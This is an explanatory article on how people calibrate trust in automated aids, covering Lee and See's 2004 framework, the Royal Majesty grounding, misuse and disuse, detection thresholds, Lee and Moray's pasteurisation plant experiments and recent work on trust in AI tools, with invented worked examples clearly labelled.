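# Trust calibration between people and automated systems: the Lee and See framework and the Dzindolet experiments on aids that err

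## Automated aids, their errors and human trust

An automated aid is a machine or program that gives a person a judgment, warning or recommendation, or carries out a task for them. Examples include autopilots, smoke alarms and programs that mark suspicious spots on medical scans. All of them make mistakes, so anyone who works with one has to keep deciding whether to go along with it. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an aid and what the aid can do. Psychologists and engineers study it because people follow aids that have failed and also turn down aids that would do the job better than they do.

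*Trust in automation*, an influential review by John Lee and Katrina See, engineers at the University of Iowa, appeared in *Human Factors* in 2004. It begins with examples of too much trust and too little, including a cruise ship whose crew believed its navigation system for far too long and paper mills where some operators would not accept new automatic controllers.

### The ship and the paper mills

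The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground the following evening on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket, with 1,509 people on board. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, traces the navigation error to the cable of the ship's satellite-navigation (GPS) antenna, which disconnected about 52 minutes out of port. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading and ignores wind and current. It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in all and showed two small abbreviations on its screen, but it was in the chart room, away from the console where the officer on watch spent most of his time. The receiver also marked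 its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the wrong positions while wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart always matched it. They also relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Because both devices were now calculating from the same compass and speed readings, their positions matched and the alarm never sounded. An independent radio-navigation receiver was working properly, but nobody compared its position with the GPS position carefully enough to notice the difference. The chief officer mistook a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The setting sun kept him from confirming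 it by eye, and he saw nothing worrying on the displays. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later testified that he did this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights, and then blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action.

By then the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Lee and See say it drifted off course for 24 hours, but the investigators wrote that the crew had missed the error for more than 34 hours, nearly the whole voyage. The officers had decent grounds for trusting the GPS, which had worked well for three and a half years. The NTSB thought the officers might have concluded from this record that they didn't need a second source of position.

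Some paper mill operators made the opposite error and rejected the automatic controllers, so the mills lost part of the benefit. Lee and See take the case from Shoshana Zuboff, who studied the arrival of computers in industrial plants and published her findings in 1988. Her interview with a boiler operator suggests why people might resist. He used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and he disliked working away from all that. He had reason to be uncomfortable, since computerisation had removed the cues he used to tell whether things were going well. The evidence here is much thinner than for the ship, since nobody holds an inquiry when a good controller goes unused, and Lee and See put no figure on what the mills lost.

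### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures the names that Lee and See adopted. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as the ship's officers did. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, as the mill operators did. Parasuraman and Riley also defined abuse, which happens when designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the people who will have to work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. The Royal Majesty is a good example. Its GPS receiver had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer never connected one, and the cruise line had not trained its officers adequately in the automated features. Both omissions contributed to the officers' misuse of the automation.

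Judging whether people rely on an aid too much or too little requires a standard. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses an imagined rational decision maker, who relies on an aid only when doing so brings the largest gain or the smallest loss. Relying on the aid when this person would not is misuse, and refusing to rely on it when this person would is disuse. Whether an aid is worth using therefore depends on how accurate its user would be without it, as well as on the aid's own accuracy. If all errors are equally serious, and someone must either follow an aid throughout or ignore it, an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time is worth following for a person who would be right 60 per cent of the time alone, but not for one who would be right 80 per cent of the time.

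Experiments have shown people both underusing automation and relying on it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues cite work by Riley in which students preferred manual control even when it was clearly not the best strategy. They also cite a 1994 experiment in which an aid gave pilots a poor flight plan, and many of them then explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had no aid. The second result is more troubling because the aid seems to have cut short the search for good options as well as adding a bad one.

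All this treats reliance as all or nothing. Lee and See concede that it usually comes in degrees, since automation can have many modes and a person may hand over only some of the work. They keep the simpler version because it makes misuse and disuse easier to discuss.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

According to Parasuraman and Riley, a common cause of disuse is an alarm that goes off when nothing is wrong. A few terms from the study of detection help explain why such alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose an aid scans 200 suitcases for knives, and 40 of them contain one. Each suitcase either contains a knife or does not, and the aid either raises an alarm or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented.

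| | Knife (40 suitcases) | No knife (160 suitcases) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 hits | 16 false alarms |
| Silence | 8 misses | 144 correct rejections |

The aid makes 24 errors, of which 8 are missed knives and 16 are false alarms. Its makers could change this mix without improving the scanner by moving the threshold, which is how strong the evidence of a knife in an X-ray image must be before the alarm sounds. If they lowered it, the aid might catch 38 knives and miss only 2, but it would also sound for 48 harmless suitcases. That would mean 6 more knives found and 32 more needless searches. The change is worthwhile only if missing a knife is more than about five times as bad as searching a harmless suitcase (32 divided by 6 is 5.3), which depends on the consequences of each error and not on the scanner.

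The depth sounder on the Royal Majesty had an alarm that was normally set to sound when less than three metres of water remained under the keel. In harbour, where the water is always shallow, crews set the threshold to zero so that the alarm would not sound continuously. On this voyage nobody set it back, so the alarm missed several places at sea where the ship had much less than three metres beneath it. The NTSB estimated that the usual setting might have warned the second officer as long as 40 minutes before the grounding.

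The last term is the base rate, which is how often the thing the aid looks for is present. In the example it is 40 in 200, or 20 per cent. It is a property of the suitcases, so the same scanner at the same threshold would give a different mix of outcomes in an airport where knives were rarer. Parasuraman and Riley held that designers often forget the base rate when they set the trade-off between false alarms and misses. When targets are rare, even an accurate aid can raise more false alarms than true ones, and the people who have to answer them stop responding.

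Dzindolet and colleagues summarise a 1985 mathematical analysis of monitoring tasks by Sorkin and Woods. In that analysis, the threshold that gave the best performance for the aid alone did not give the best performance for the aid and its human operator together. The choice of threshold therefore also has to account for how the person responds.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

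Lee and See explain the behaviors of misuse and disuse partly by an attitude, trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve his or her goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be another human being or a machine. The definition includes vulnerability because someone who does not depend on the agent has no occasion to trust it. It includes uncertainty because operators need trust when the automation is too complex to understand completely, and would not need it if they could predict every output.

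Other writers had used the word "trust" differently. Some defined it as an expectation about what another party would do. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), whose definition Lee and See call the most widely accepted, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. A third group used it for the exposed position people are in once they have acted.

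Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance using a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this scheme, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, as far as circumstances allow. For example, an officer on the Royal Majesty might have believed that the GPS had been accurate for years. That belief made him confident that it would bring the ship to Boston, and this attitude is trust. He then intended to use the GPS for his hourly positions and copied its coordinates onto the chart each hour, and this behaviour is reliance.

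Separating the steps matters because people do not always use an aid they trust. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect use, whatever the operator thinks of the machine. So a manager who finds an aid unused cannot conclude that the staff distrust it, and a campaign to raise their trust would not help people who need a quicker way to turn it on. People may also rely on an aid they do not trust much, because the rules require it or they have no other way to do the work.

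Researchers measure trust, an attitude, with questionnaires and reliance, a behaviour, with logs of button presses, and neither measure can replace the other. Lee and See judged that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, but stressed that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. In the US Army report *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) still describe it as unclear how closely pilots' stated trust matches their actual use of automation.

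### Where the research came from

The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might govern people's dealings with automation much as it governs their dealings with each other. Bonnie Muir developed the idea in 1987 by applying psychologists' theories of interpersonal trust to machines. Dzindolet and colleagues describe her as arguing that people will find automation trustworthy if it is predictable, dependable and inspires faith that it will behave as expected in new situations. She also predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly while the machine worked without error.

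John Lee, who later co-wrote the 2004 review, tested some of this with Neville Moray in experiments published in 1992 and 1994. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and could easily switch between the two. One subsystem failed from time to time under either kind of control. At the end of each session the participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. Some leaned towards automation and others towards manual control, and they rarely switched a subsystem from one to the other during a session, even after a failure.

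Dzindolet and colleagues treat that last result as evidence against Muir's prediction. The inference is shaky because her prediction was about trust and the result is about reliance. A participant's trust could have dropped sharply, but not far enough to make changing control seem worthwhile.

Trust between people may not be the right model for trust in machines. Lee and See regard qualities such as loyalty and goodwill as central to trust between people, and machines have neither. They reply that automation carries its designers' intentions and that people readily attribute motives to machines. But they also report an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which people treated human and machine partners differently. Participants could hand over control of a pump in a simulated plant either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same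 controller ran the pump in both conditions. Participants who thought that others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but no such pattern appeared with the machine. Trust in the partner also predicted delegation to the machine more strongly than delegation to the supposed human. One explanation is that people share responsibility with a colleague but feel solely responsible for what a machine does. If so, the human model is a useful starting point, but its predictions need to be tested on machines before anyone relies on them.

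The US military had practical reasons to be interested in how people trust automated aids. In Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 35 of 148 American battle deaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking*. An aid that helps soldiers identify what they are looking at could save lives if they believe it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The armed forces were introducing many automated aids on the assumption that a person and a computer together would outperform either alone. Dzindolet and colleagues found some studies that supported this assumption and others in which the pair did worse than it should have. In their own experiments, they briefly showed students photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was there. The students had an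 aid that was sometimes wrong.

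## Matching trust to what the automation can do

An aid that is sometimes wrong deserves partial trust. Lee and See hold that trust is appropriate when it matches what the automation can do, and they describe that match by its calibration, resolution and specificity.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". Lee and See draw it as a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust equals capability on the diagonal. Overtrust is the area above the diagonal, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and they expect it to lead to misuse. Distrust is the area below, where trust falls short of capability, and they expect it to lead to disuse. A person whose low trust matches a bad aid's low capability does not distrust it in this sense.

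Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when capability varies widely but trust barely changes. People seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See cite studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while others' changed relatively little.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the automation or a particular time. When functional specificity is high, a person's trust reflects what each function or mode can do; when it is low, trust reflects only the system as a whole. When temporal specificity is high, trust changes from moment to moment as capability does, including when a new situation makes the automation better or worse; when it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes. The officers on the Royal Majesty had a level of trust in the GPS receiver that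 suited its satellite mode but was far too high for its dead-reckoning mode, and their trust did not fall when the receiver switched to dead reckoning.

Lee and See report experiments on simulated plants in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers who use AI tools, still uses Lee and See's vocabulary. It equates the duty to understand a tool's limits with calibration, and the duty to verify in proportion to the task and the tool with functional specificity, since a lawyer can verify that way only by knowing which tasks the tool is good at.

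Calibration, resolution and specificity can each fail while the other two hold, but only if calibration means that trust matches the automation's capability on average. If trust matched capability for every function at every moment, good resolution and specificity would follow automatically. Lee and See do not specify in their definition which kind of match they mean, and the difference has practical consequences.

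### An aid that is better by day

Suppose an aid judges 1,000 cases, 500 by day and 500 by night. It is right 95 per cent of the time by day and 65 per cent by night, or 80 per cent overall. Its operator knows that she is right 75 per cent of the time, day or night, and she follows the aid whenever she trusts it more than she trusts herself. Real operators sometimes behave this way. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, cite a 1994 experiment by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation that they trusted less than their own ability.

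The table gives her results for five patterns of trust. All the numbers are invented.

| Her trust in the aid | By day | By night | When she follows it | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the aid in each condition | 95 | 65 | By day only | 850 |
| Fixed at the aid's average | 80 | 80 | Always | 800 |
| Slightly higher by day | 82 | 78 | Always | 800 |
| Ten points too low throughout | 85 | 55 | By day only | 850 |
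| Twenty-five points too low throughout | 70 | 40 | Never | 750 |

Trust fixed at 80 is perfectly calibrated overall, but it has no temporal specificity. If she always follows the aid, she gets 475 cases right by day and 325 by night. If she does the night cases herself, she gets 375 of them right, which accounts for the extra 50. Trust of 82 by day and 78 by night has some specificity, because she has noticed that the aid is worse in the dark, but its resolution is poor. Her trust falls by only four points when the aid's capability falls by 30, and she loses the same 50 cases.

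If her trust is ten points too low in both conditions, she still makes the right choice both times, because 85 and 55 fall on either side of her own 75. Miscalibration begins to matter when it is large enough to move her trust across 75. If her trust is 25 points too low, she never uses the aid and does worse than someone who follows it blindly.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) take the same idea further. They imagine a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A user can still reasonably trust this model on some kinds of case if an explanation reveals that it is more likely to be right about those, as a credit-scoring model might be for certain groups of applicants. They conclude that "trust in model correctness" has little to do with a model's general performance. The user needs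 access to the patterns that separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Trust and capability have no common scale

The example expressed trust as a percentage, which made it easy to compare with the aid's accuracy. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and there is no rule for deciding whether a score of five out of seven matches an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time. Without a common scale, the diagonal is undefined, so researchers cannot tell whether a person's trust falls above or below it.

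Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, ran into this problem when they built a chatbot that tracks calibration during use. Their software keeps one number between 0 and 1 for the user's trust and another for the system's trustworthiness, and it reports a mismatch when the two differ by more than a threshold. They set the system's starting number to 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a general benchmark. They set each user's starting number by averaging answers to a seven-point questionnaire and rescaling the result so that 1 became 0 and 7 became 1.

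The 15 participants were fairly well disposed towards the chatbot, averaging about 5 out of 7 on intention to trust, but their starting scores averaged only 0.658. The software therefore placed all 15 in "under-trust" before any of them had used it. A participant needed to average more than 6 out of 7 to avoid that label. The questionnaire also included items on privacy concerns that the researchers had not reverse-scored, so worrying more about privacy raised a participant's trust score.

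Ding and colleagues attributed the result to a measurement mismatch. The size of the gap was no easier to interpret than its sign. They had set the lowest threshold for legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, so that the software would intervene most readily there. But when they recalculated from the logs, the gap crossed the threshold least often in the legal sessions, on 64 per cent of steps compared with 82 per cent in the financial tasks, because the gaps in the legal sessions were smaller.

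Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to give trust scores a more general meaning. They showed 938 people short videos about police facial recognition or about paying by face, and asked them to rate their trust both on a standard questionnaire and in words, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers matched the scores to the words and treated complete trust as a sign of possible overtrust. But they did not measure how well either system worked, and the participants had only seen a video, so the study cannot show that anyone who trusted completely was mistaken. Beltrão and colleagues urge researchers to interpret the scores in context.

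Much of the experimental literature has a milder form of this problem. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers on trust calibration. Researchers most often compared people's trust in a more reliable and a less reliable system, and inferred calibration if the more reliable one got the higher rating. That result shows that people can tell the systems apart, which is closer to resolution than to calibration. It cannot show overtrust or distrust, because both ratings might be much too high or much too low.

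Some of the papers used correlations instead. For example, Merritt and colleagues measured "trust sensitivity", which is how much a person's trust changes as the automation's actual reliability changes. They conceded that people with high trust sensitivity might overreact to those changes and so rely on the automation poorly.

One remedy is to ask people how often they think the aid is right, so that their answers and its accuracy are both percentages. *From Process to Evidence* partly takes this approach. It counts a lawyer as well calibrated when the lawyer's confidence in a tool matches what the tool can do, and sets trust itself aside. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes the habit of measuring trust with one overall rating, and compares repeated judgments with the system's performance on particular cases.

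The drawback is that an estimate of accuracy is a belief, and in the scheme Lee and See borrowed from Ajzen and Fishbein, beliefs are further from behaviour than trust is. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) warns that people's reported beliefs about an AI system can change after feedback while their reliance on it does not. The remedy still seems worthwhile, because researchers can at least show when such an estimate is wrong.

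### Why a good match does not settle when to rely

People could have the same trust in the aid, exactly on the diagonal, and still need to use it differently, because the best choice also depends on how accurate they are without it. In the day and night example, a person who is right 75 per cent of the time should use the aid only by day. A person who is right 60 per cent of the time should also use it at night, because always following it gives 80 per cent and following it only by day gives 77.5. Someone who is right 97 per cent of the time should never follow it.

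The severity of each kind of error matters too. Suppose that in 100 night cases the aid makes 5 misses and 30 false alarms, while the person alone makes 15 misses and 10 false alarms. The person makes fewer errors, 25 against 35. But if a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 5*k* + 30 for the aid and 15*k* + 10 for the person, so the aid is the better choice when *k* is greater than 2. Where a miss could kill someone, it would be right to follow the aid even though it makes more errors. *Trust in AI* (2022) accordingly recommends combining scores for a model's trustworthiness with an analysis of risks and consequences before deciding how far to involve a human.

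Lee and See write that good calibration, high resolution and high specificity of trust can mitigate misuse and disuse. They treat self-confidence as a separate influence on reliance, so their graph's label for calibrated trust, "leading to appropriate use", is too strong. They cite a study of a car navigation aid whose errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where the drivers were more confident in themselves, than in an unfamiliar one.

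Self-confidence can also be wrong. Lee and See describe another experiment in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that was based on their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) cites a study which concluded that people need correct confidence in themselves before they can rely on AI appropriately. It also cites a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which displaying the AI's confidence for each case improved trust calibration but not performance. One would expect this result if people weigh their trust in the aid against their confidence in themselves.

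Matching trust to capability by degrees is more useful where reliance also comes in degrees. A lawyer can sensibly check a tool's citations more thoroughly the less she trusts it, even though she could not decide whether to use the tool from trust alone.

Visser and colleagues question whether a single scale from low to high trust can represent what people need. They draw on psychologists who treat trust and wariness as separate dimensions, so that a person can expect benefits from a partner while watching closely for harm. Reducing someone's trust makes them rely less on the aid both when it is right and when it is wrong. To prevent misuse, they argue, people need to be able to spot reasons not to rely on the aid in a particular case. In the day and night example, a general warning that lowered the woman's trust from 80 to 70 at all hours would make her stop using the aid altogether and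 get 50 fewer answers right. But she could avoid this loss just by knowing that the aid is worse at night, which Lee and See would call specificity. Visser and colleagues also concede that the two-dimensional view has had few empirical tests, so the case for adding a second dimension is weak so far.

### Trust that is right by luck

Trust can also match capability for bad reasons. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts an AI model because its interface looks polished. The user may well be right, because a developer with a large budget can afford both a good interface and a good model, but the interface does not make the model accurate. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by imagining a change in how well the model does its job, with all else equal. If the user's trust would not change, it is unwarranted,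 even if it is at the correct level.

Writers often merge warranted trust and appropriate trust. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), warranted trust can be expected to be mostly appropriate, but appropriate trust need not be warranted. Wischnewski and colleagues give reputation and human-like appearance as examples of things that raise trust without making a system more reliable. Gossip can have a similar effect. Lee and See cite a 1995 study in which false alarms tended to slow people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this.

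Trust that is right by luck works as well as warranted trust on any one occasion, but the two differ when the aid changes. If an update makes the aid worse, a user who trusted it because of its interface will carry on as before, while one who was tracking its results may notice.

The causal test sets no time limit on how quickly trust must respond to a change in capability. The Royal Majesty's officers had good reason to trust their GPS, which had given good positions for three and a half years. When the antenna cable came loose, the receiver's capability collapsed but their trust did not change. Whether that trust was warranted depends on how quickly it had to respond. A causal link also doesn't guarantee the right level of trust. The woman whose trust was 25 points too low throughout responded fully to the difference between day and night, but she still never used the aid. Requiring warrant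 therefore supplements calibration but cannot replace it.

### When there is no right answer to match

Every task so far has had a correct answer, but Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many decisions people now bring to AI do not. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, and the hiker takes it. But the path has no trees for shelter, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips and injures their head. By the usual measures nothing went wrong, because the recommendation was correct and the hiker followed it. Benk and Sokol ask what anyone can learn about the quality of the decision from the hiker's trust in the tool.

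They explain the problem with a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, the possible states and their consequences are known, and any missing probabilities could in principle be found. In a large-world problem, some of this is unknown and cannot be found out, and the person may not even have settled what they want. Benk and Sokol say that trust calibration makes three assumptions that often fail in large worlds:

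- someone can establish whether the AI's output is correct;
- the standard for judging the AI stays the same, although the AI may change what its user believes or wants;
- the goals and the options are fixed before the AI gives its advice.

Following advice is also only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI to help people work out their goals and options and choose a strategy, as well as helping them make the final choice.

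They also point out that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI. An experiment that uses one count for both cannot test whether calibrated trust leads to appropriate reliance, which is the main practical reason for wanting calibrated trust. The criticism is fair for studies that record only behaviour. It applies less well to the automation experiments that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, since many of these also collected trust ratings, and only 18 of the 96 papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal.

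A defender of the framework can answer the hiker example from Lee and See's definition, which ties trust to the person's goals. The hiker presumably wanted to arrive unhurt, and the tool could only identify the shorter path. Trusting it about distance but not safety would have been functional specificity, so the framework can explain what went wrong. This defence works only if the hiker had already realised that shelter mattered. Lee and See's framework is much more useful for deciding how far to trust an answer than for working out what to ask.

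The defender can also point to two concessions by Benk and Sokol. They accept that calibration is useful for small-world problems, which include much of the work done with automated aids, such as checking whether a suitcase contains a knife. They also admit that their alternative, judging a decision by how it was made, is hard to apply, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury. They are less persuaded by attempts to defend calibration with decision theory, because these assume known values for each outcome and an optimal benchmark, which only a small world can supply.

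Lee has since accepted that the idea of trust in automation needs rethinking. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2021) gave two reasons: automation is becoming more capable, and organisational hierarchies are flattening.

Matching trust to capability is hardest to defend when an AI changes what its user wants. For Lee and See, capability is the ability to serve a person's goals, so if the AI's advice changes those goals, there is no fixed level for trust to match. Jacovi and colleagues would have people state explicitly what they are trusting a model to do. That would keep the standard constant, but someone who took good advice and changed their mind would then be judging the AI by a goal they no longer had.

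## How trust forms and changes with experience

People need to know what an aid can do to trust it appropriately, and they learn much of this by using it. Lee and See describe a loop in which information about the aid shapes a person's beliefs. Those beliefs affect trust, trust affects the intention to rely on the aid, and intention affects whether the person relies on it. Relying on the aid then gives the person new information.

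### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for, and whether the person is using it for that.

The Royal Majesty's officers knew their GPS receiver's performance well, but a good record does not show weaknesses that have not yet come up. On that voyage they needed to know about the receiver's process, which had changed to dead reckoning.

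People also infer one kind of information from another, such as guessing how a controller works from its output. Trust based on several kinds tends to be steadier than trust based on one, but it weakens when they conflict. Some evidence suggests that people distinguish the three kinds. In one of Lee and Moray's experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant, participants rated their trust on a separate scale for each. Changes in how well the plant ran mostly affected the performance ratings, while the presence of a fault mostly affected the process ratings.

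Muir expected trust in a machine to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, as it may between partners in a relationship. Muir and Moray found the reverse order in experiments published in 1996, with faith mattering early and predictability late. Lee and See point out that the operators in those experiments had a written description of the automation's purpose before they knew its record, and conclude that trust develops in no fixed order and depends on the information a person has.

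Later researchers did not find Muir and Moray's order either. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the tasks with 12 male students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout, as it was in later studies with a driving simulator and with engineering students. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 attempt by Lee and colleagues as failed. Twelve students are too few to establish a new order. Lee and See's looser claim is compatible with either result, so these experiments do little to test it.

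### Analysis, analogy and feeling

Information can affect trust by three routes. People using the analytic route weigh the evidence, for instance by estimating from experience how often the aid is right. The analogical route takes less effort. People trust the aid as they trust other things in the same category, or they go by rules, reputation and what colleagues tell them. For example, they trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the role. The affective route is emotional, as when an aid does something unexpected and the user feels uneasy.

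Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an affective response, and think that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse. Much of their evidence comes from gambling experiments. Healthy participants showed a bodily stress response before risky choices, and began to avoid them before consciously recognising the risk. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but kept choosing badly. None of the participants was judging a machine, so applying the results to automation requires a further inference.

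The three routes to trust are hard to tell apart in data. In a survey of more than 1,400 people about websites, judgments of credibility depended heavily on features such as a quick response, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. People were clearly not just checking whether the content was accurate. They may have been reasoning by analogy, since a street address is typical of real businesses, or they may have felt reassured, but the survey does not show which.

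### The pasteurisation plant experiments

Lee and Moray's work with the pasteurisation plant is the best-known attempt to measure how trust forms and changes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that participants in the 1992 study controlled two pumps and a heater through 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40. During a fault, a pump missed the operator's set rate by an average of 15 to 35 per cent, depending on the size of the fault.

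From the participants' ratings, Lee and Moray fitted an equation for trust. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, print it with its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it is:

trust(*t*) = 0.570 trust(*t* − 1) − 0.740 fault(*t*) + 0.296 fault(*t* − 1) + 0.062 performance(*t*) − 0.013 performance(*t* − 1)

Here *t* is the current trial and *t* − 1 the one before. Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance runs from 0 to 100 and measures the operator and the automation together. Fault is coded 0 for no fault and from 1 (smallest) to 4 (largest) otherwise. Lee and Moray found that including trials before *t* − 1 did not improve the fit.

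If performance stays at 80 with no faults, the equation settles at a trust of 9.1. A single 30 per cent fault (code 3) immediately lowers trust to 6.9. If the next two trials are free of faults, trust rises to 8.7 and then 8.9. If the fault continues, trust falls to 6.5, then 6.3, and levels off near 6.0. A real fault would usually reduce performance too, so trust would fall further. Most of the drop is immediate, and a smaller part is spread over later trials, which Lee and See call inertia.

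The equation describes the range of conditions in the experiment and should not be extended far beyond it. Perfect performance with no faults would give a trust of 11.4 on a ten-point scale. The coefficients also depend on the length of a trial, which was six minutes. Raeth and Reising applied an extended version of the equation to an imagined mission, in 12-second steps, to predict when fighter pilots would hand work to automation. With a coefficient of 0.570, the remaining effect of a past disturbance halves about every 1.2 steps, which is about seven minutes in the plant but only 15 seconds in the cockpit. Nobody had shown that pilots' trust recovers so much faster. Raeth and Reising acknowledge that matching the original interval would have been more accurate.

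Perceived risk, as well as trust, influences whether people use automation. So does the wish to learn how the plant behaves, which leads some operators to deliberately let it run worse for a while. Lee and Moray focused on self-confidence and found that operators tended to choose whichever they trusted more, the automation or their own manual control.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, his doctoral dissertation, reports a second time-series model, which predicts use of the automation. Raeth and Reising give its form:

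use(*t*) = *a* × use(*t* − 1) + *b* × [trust(*t*) − self-confidence(*t*)] + *c* × individual bias + random variation

This model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. These percentages do not show how much trust and self-confidence add to the prediction, because the model also includes each person's bias for or against automation and what the operator did on the previous trial. Participants seldom switched between manual and automatic control, so past use alone would predict a good deal. The model also described operators' behaviour in another experiment with different faults. There the biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes to automation, so they seem to reflect real characteristics of the operators.

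### An unused aid cannot show that it has improved

Lee and Moray observed that trust did not recover fully when the automation became more reliable again. Their trust equation cannot reproduce this because it always brings trust back to 9.1 once faults stop and performance returns to 80.

Lee and See suggest that the loop may explain it. Someone who distrusts an aid is unlikely to use it, and so may never find out that it has improved. Whether this happens depends on what people can observe. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, give two examples. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they do not accept its information, but nobody can judge a photocopier's sorting function without using it. The controller of a pump can also be judged only by using it.

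A simplified rule, with invented figures, shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that at each step an operator's trust in an aid moves 20 per cent of the way towards the capability she observes. The aid's capability suddenly falls from 0.90 to 0.60, stays there for four steps and then returns to 0.90. The operator knows that her own capability is 0.75, and she uses the aid whenever her trust in it is higher than that.

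| Step | Aid's capability | Trust if she can observe the idle aid | Trust if she cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Her trust falls too slowly at first. She relies on the aid through all four bad steps (at step 3 her trust is 0.754, still just above 0.75), although she would do better by hand, which is misuse. Then she takes over, just as the aid recovers. If she can watch it while she works, she returns to it after one step. Otherwise, her trust stays at 0.72 and she never goes back. This is disuse, and it results from the same slow adjustment as the misuse.

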